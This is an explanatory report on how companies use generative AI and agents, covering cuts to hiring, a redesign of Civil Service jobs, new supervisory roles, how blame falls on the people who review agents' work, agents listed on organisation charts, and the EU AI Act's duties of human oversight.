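At one company, managers introduced a tool to check documents against the company's approval rules. They hoped that each reviewer would handle twice as many documents and that they could cut the next year's hiring of reviewers by more than 90%, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. But they had trouble persuading reviewers to take on double the work. Some reviewers finished a document in two minutes, while others still took more than ten, and managers considered offering gift cards to speed them up. Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026) reports the hiring cut as already made, so it is unclear whether the company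 had carried it out or only planned it.

Managers often need help from the people whose work they want to automate, because those people know how to write the instructions and judge the results. One employee told the interviewers that cooperating would be like building their own coffin. Some managers also use AI to watch their staff. Huxiu describes supervisors who start the day with an AI-generated report on each person's workload and error rate, and can immediately ask why someone slowed down in a particular hour. Masters and colleagues had raised this kind of surveillance as an objection to manager agents.

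When employees experiment on their own, they often automate the work of moving and chasing information between systems. The researchers sorted about 100 examples of software that people had built with AI, and Faisal reports that 80% automated tasks people used to do by hand, such as updating spreadsheets and chasing documents. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had no programming experience, built a program that monitors filtration rates.

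Someone has to maintain these programs. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard with AI but gave up after working out the cost. A ready-made product cost $30 to $100 a month, and the firm did not want its recruiting manager to become a part-time software engineer.

Experiments can also create work for colleagues. Interviewees used the term "Claude grenade" for a long AI-generated text sent to other people, such as seven pages of instructions for the IT team. The sender may produce it in seconds, but the recipients have to work out what it means. Much of the checking, called "botsitting" in Glean's survey, then falls on people who did not choose to use the AI.

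Other employees keep their methods secret. A legal assistant whose AI-drafted letters impressed two partners at his firm refused to share how he wrote them, because he saw the method as an advantage. An executive at another company found that staff were hiding the ten hours a week they saved, because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs.

They had reason to be cautious. Of the AI uses for which interviewees described a clear benefit, 55% increased the company's output and 19% cut its costs. Only 7% directly benefited employees, mostly by removing tedious work, and just 1% gave employees more rest. An employee who reveals a time saving is therefore likely to be given more work.

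The third pattern is reorganisation. Some companies have merged the jobs of product manager, designer, developer and tester. Others have one person find new customers, sell to them and look after them afterwards. At a construction company, a project manager used to phone every building site each morning, collect progress reports and compile them into a daily update for clients. An agent now collects the reports and compiles the update, and the manager uses the time to discuss more important matters with the clients.

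Interviewees tended to rate AI more highly where the company had changed more of its work around it. The reorganisation may have made the AI more useful, but companies may also have reorganised only around uses that already worked well. The surrounding work did matter at one equipment manufacturer, which could easily have used AI to translate its product's interface into ten languages but dropped the idea because it lacked the support staff to answer customers in all of them.

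### Fewer hires and few layoffs

Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI. According to Neely, about a third of the hiring reductions came from not replacing people who resigned, and most of the rest came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. Only two companies described laying people off because automation had eliminated their positions, although another five had dismissed employees who firmly refused to use AI. Neely also reports that ten companies had hired more people because of AI, mainly to introduce the tools.

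The low number of layoffs counts only the companies' own employees in the United States. Nine companies cut contracts with outside suppliers of software development, customer service, legal work or similar services. One financial company stopped using more than 100 overseas contractors who had worked on data and software. For those contractors, the effect may have been much the same as a layoff.

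Interviews cannot establish that AI caused the fall in hiring, because a company may blame AI for recruitment cuts it would have made anyway. Ledingham and colleagues tested the link using Civil Service job adverts. They defined a task's exposure as the share of its content that current AI systems could perform, and compared 949 groups of jobs, each from one department, profession and grade. Groups with greater exposure before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 later had fewer adverts. In the second year after the release, each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with about 10% fewer adverts.

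The link was weak in the first year and persisted until the data ended in March 2026, which fits gradual adoption of AI. It held when the researchers excluded the largest groups and allowed for separate changes in administrative grades. But they did not know which departments were using AI, and the adverts had started to shift slightly before ChatGPT came out, so something else could account for part of the fall.

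Hiring fewer people affects juniors in particular. One company in Anthropic's study decided it no longer needed junior analysts, because executives could use AI to query the company's databases themselves. Neely objects that juniors learn what to question in the results by writing those queries and defending them. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic itself has been hiring a smaller share of juniors for technical jobs.

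A law firm in the study now uses AI to write first drafts of some legal documents, and has junior and senior lawyers review and revise them together so that the juniors can develop their judgement. This could preserve some of the juniors' training, but it takes up senior lawyers' time, and the juniors still get less practice at writing a document from scratch.

### From doing the work to supervising it

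The companies in MIT's study mostly used generative AI for three kinds of problem. In the first, simple tasks pile up and keep people from more valuable work, and AI does those tasks faster. In the second, somebody has to consult experts from several fields and combine their advice, and AI uses the experts' past writing to predict what they would say. In the third, a newcomer needs extra time to do a complex task, and AI helps them work as if they had more experience.

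In all three cases, professional and technical workers did less of the work by hand and more supervisory control (overseeing and analysing a process a machine carries out). This is new to many people in law and healthcare, but airline pilots and power station operators have worked this way for decades.

*Humans in the Loop* uses these older occupations to explain why the new jobs could turn out well or badly. Operators in nuclear power and aerospace generally have interesting, well-paid work, though it can be intense. People who oversee automated machines in factories are often paid less, and employers find those jobs harder to fill. Generative AI could produce a similar range of jobs. Reading a hundred AI-drafted letters a day is tedious for a clerk, while working out why a supplier's account contradicts the order takes more skill.

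The companies used generative AI in very different ways, which the study takes as evidence that management affects the quality of these jobs. It recommends interfaces that let people see what the system is doing, jobs that allow them to learn and move on, and training in judgement and the subject itself. It found that employees had considerable freedom over how they used the tools, though the reviewers at the company that wanted to double their output probably had less.

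### Civil Service jobs redesigned on paper

Ledingham and colleagues explored what jobs might look like if AI took over the tasks it could do. They worked in five stages.

1. A language model read each advert and listed the tasks in it, about 2.7 million in all.
2. Eight models scored each task from 0 to 1 for its exposure, and the researchers averaged the scores.
3. The researchers calculated each job's average exposure and how much its tasks varied. They assumed that adverts list the most time-consuming tasks first, so each task counted three-quarters as much as the one before it.
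4. For 10,000 jobs with high and varied exposure, a model removed the tasks it thought AI could do, replaced each with a new one, and filled any time left over.
5. For 80 teams, a model removed one post from each, took out the tasks AI could do and regrouped the rest into new jobs.

An invented advert for an accounts clerk illustrates the third stage. It lists four tasks: matching invoices (exposure 0.8), chasing suppliers (0.6), settling disputes (0.3) and phoning budget holders (0.1). With the weights above, these tasks take up about 37%, 27%, 21% and 15% of the week, and the job's average exposure is 0.53. A second job where every task scored 0.53 would have the same average but no variation. The researchers would consider redesigning the first job, because the clerk could move into the tasks with lower exposure. They see a weaker case for keeping the second job as it is.

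They put about 6% of Civil Service posts in that second category, which they call "displacement". They took the quarter of posts with the highest exposure, then the quarter of those with the least variation, which always gives about 6%. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how many posts AI will eliminate.

Job titles were a poor guide to exposure. Profession and grade together explained only 4% of the variation between tasks, while differences among tasks within a single job explained 65%. Two clerks on the same grade could therefore need their jobs redesigned in quite different ways.

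In the redesigned jobs, administration fell from 30% to 24.6% of working time, while assurance, or checking that work is sound, rose from 8.7% to 14.5%. In a 37-hour week, checking would rise from about 3.2 hours to 5.4.

Most of the replacement tasks explain this increase. When the model gave a task to AI, it tended to give the person the job of overseeing the AI on that task, and 66% of the new tasks explicitly involved reviewing or checking AI output. The model also filled spare time with work such as keeping trackers, writing regular summaries and sampling cases for quality. The jobs' average exposure barely changed even when the researchers required this extra work to be something AI could not already do well.

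The model's instructions partly explain this. It had to replace every task it removed and fill any spare time, so it could not propose a shorter week or leave the work unchecked. The researchers also estimated the hours from each new task's position in the list rather than measuring them, so a checking task in third place got the third task's share of the week, however long the checking would take. The model replaced only 12% of the jobs' original tasks. Still, a manager who asks an AI to redesign a job may find that most of the new tasks consist of checking AI output.

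In the team exercise, the number of different jobs fell by 17.7%. The number of posts fell by 6.4% because the researchers had instructed the model to remove exactly one post per team. The model chose posts from junior and middle grades, so the redesigned teams had a larger share of senior staff. No department has made these changes. They resemble the merged jobs and reduced junior hiring that Anthropic's customers described, but the model may have learned the pattern from similar discussions in its training data.

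### Proposed jobs and real ones

Koch and Wellbrock argue that companies need an "integrator", somebody who understands both the work and the software. An integrator would turn a practical problem into a task with clear limits for an agent, decide which data the agent should treat as correct, set up approvals and tests, and teach employees to challenge the results. They also want each process to have a human owner and some employees to be trained to supervise agents.

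The table applies these roles to the council's invoices, along with two others that an organisation could separate from existing jobs.

| Role | Work on the invoices | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Process owner | Sets the payment limit and decides which cases agents must pass on | Koch and Wellbrock's proposal |
| Integrator | Connects agents to the accounts system and trains the clerks | The same proposal; ten of Anthropic's customers hired people, mainly to introduce AI |
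| Agent supervisor | Tests agents, monitors them and reviews their output | Microsoft's invoice product gives some of these duties to a person |
| Exception handler | Settles disputes the agents cannot | Clerks already do this as part of their job |
| Process reviewer | Audits samples and looks for faults that keep recurring | Dayos has a reviewer audit its agent's work |

People clearly do some of this work already, but employers are not necessarily creating separate jobs for it. Most of the new jobs that Anthropic's interviewees described instead combined several specialisms in one person. A council might well ask its clerks to handle exceptions, audit samples and maintain the agents' instructions without changing their title or pay.

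Job adverts and pay would be better evidence. Koch and Wellbrock's proposal cannot show how many employers want an integrator or what they would pay one. Ledingham and colleagues used adverts, but they mainly report how many posts departments advertised and which tasks AI could do. Researchers could count the adverts for people to supervise agents and compare the salaries with those of similar posts. This would show whether such jobs are spreading and whether they are more like the nuclear operator's job or the machine operator's.

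### When the reviewer takes the blame

The person who approves an agent's work may also have to answer for its mistakes, whatever their job title. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the organisation behind it.

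The company with the document-checking tool could easily create this problem. In a seven-hour day, a reviewer who takes ten minutes per document can handle 42, and one who takes two minutes can handle 210. If one of the 210 is seriously wrong, the records will show who approved it, but they may not show that managers had encouraged everyone to work faster or that the tool had marked the document as sound.

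Reviewers can also be careless. To judge whether one was, an organisation would need to know what evidence the reviewer saw, how much other work was waiting, and whether they could reject the document without being penalised. Koch and Wellbrock say a reviewer needs time, evidence and authority, and this condition is also a fair test of whether to blame one.

The organisation also needs to know who did what. Koch and Wellbrock cite a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish AI agents' actions from people's. If the council's agent worked through the clerk's account, the log would show the clerk's name on a payment the clerk never saw. Koch and Wellbrock recommend giving every agent its own identity, with only the permissions it needs, and a one-page charter that states its owner, its forbidden actions and how to shut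 it down.

### Calling an agent an employee

Some companies now list AI agents on their organisation charts, with names and job titles. Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from the Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on AI, tested how this affects the people who check the agents' work. They published the experiment in July 2026 as *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, and Dunham (2026) describes it in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*.

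About 1,200 managers and executives in finance and human resources had 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. Everyone saw the same documents, but the researchers told one group that an AI tool had produced them, another that they came from an AI employee called ALEX-3 that reported to the participants, and a third that they came from a human employee called Alex.

For most managers, it made little difference whether they thought an AI tool or an AI employee had done the work. But among the roughly 23% whose organisations already put agents on the organisation chart, those who thought an AI employee had done it found about 16% fewer errors than those who thought a tool had, and were more likely to ask somebody else to check the documents again.

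Wiles explains that people feel responsible for the result when they use a tool, but when they delegate to an employee they feel that some of the responsibility is no longer theirs. The request for a second check fits this explanation better than the idea that managers trusted the AI employee more.

The subgroup had only about 90 people for each version of the story, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Its members may also have differed from other managers in ways unrelated to the organisation chart. For example, companies that list agents as employees may already review work less carefully, and the label could have prompted their managers to follow that habit. Repeating the experiment at companies before and after they adopt such titles would help show whether the titles themselves make a difference.

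Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who is responsible for what it does. This would make it harder for managers to pass the checking on to somebody else. But if the owner has 30 agents and no time to review their work, the rule would create the crumple zone that Elish described. The owner would also need the power to limit what the agents do or to stop them.

### What EU law will require

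The European Union's AI Act turns some of these conditions into legal duties, but only for uses it classes as high-risk. Those probably include agents that monitor employees' performance or assign tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits, but probably not agents that match invoices. The duties would therefore be more likely to apply to the daily reports on each person's workload and errors that Huxiu describes than to the document-checking tool, if a company used both in the EU.

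Article 14 covers the design of the system. The provider, usually the company that developed it, must make it possible for people to oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is not working properly
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
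- stop the system safely.

The safeguards must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the way people use it.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies to organisations that use high-risk AI systems. The organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and suspend its use if it appears to pose a serious enough risk. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace. The organisation cannot meet these duties just by naming an employee as the overseer.

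None of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including employment uses. For AI built into certain regulated products, such as lifts, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

Neither article specifies how long a review should take. An employer could appoint a trained reviewer with full authority to reject an agent's output and still expect a decision every two minutes. A regulator or court would then have to decide whether two minutes was enough for effective oversight.
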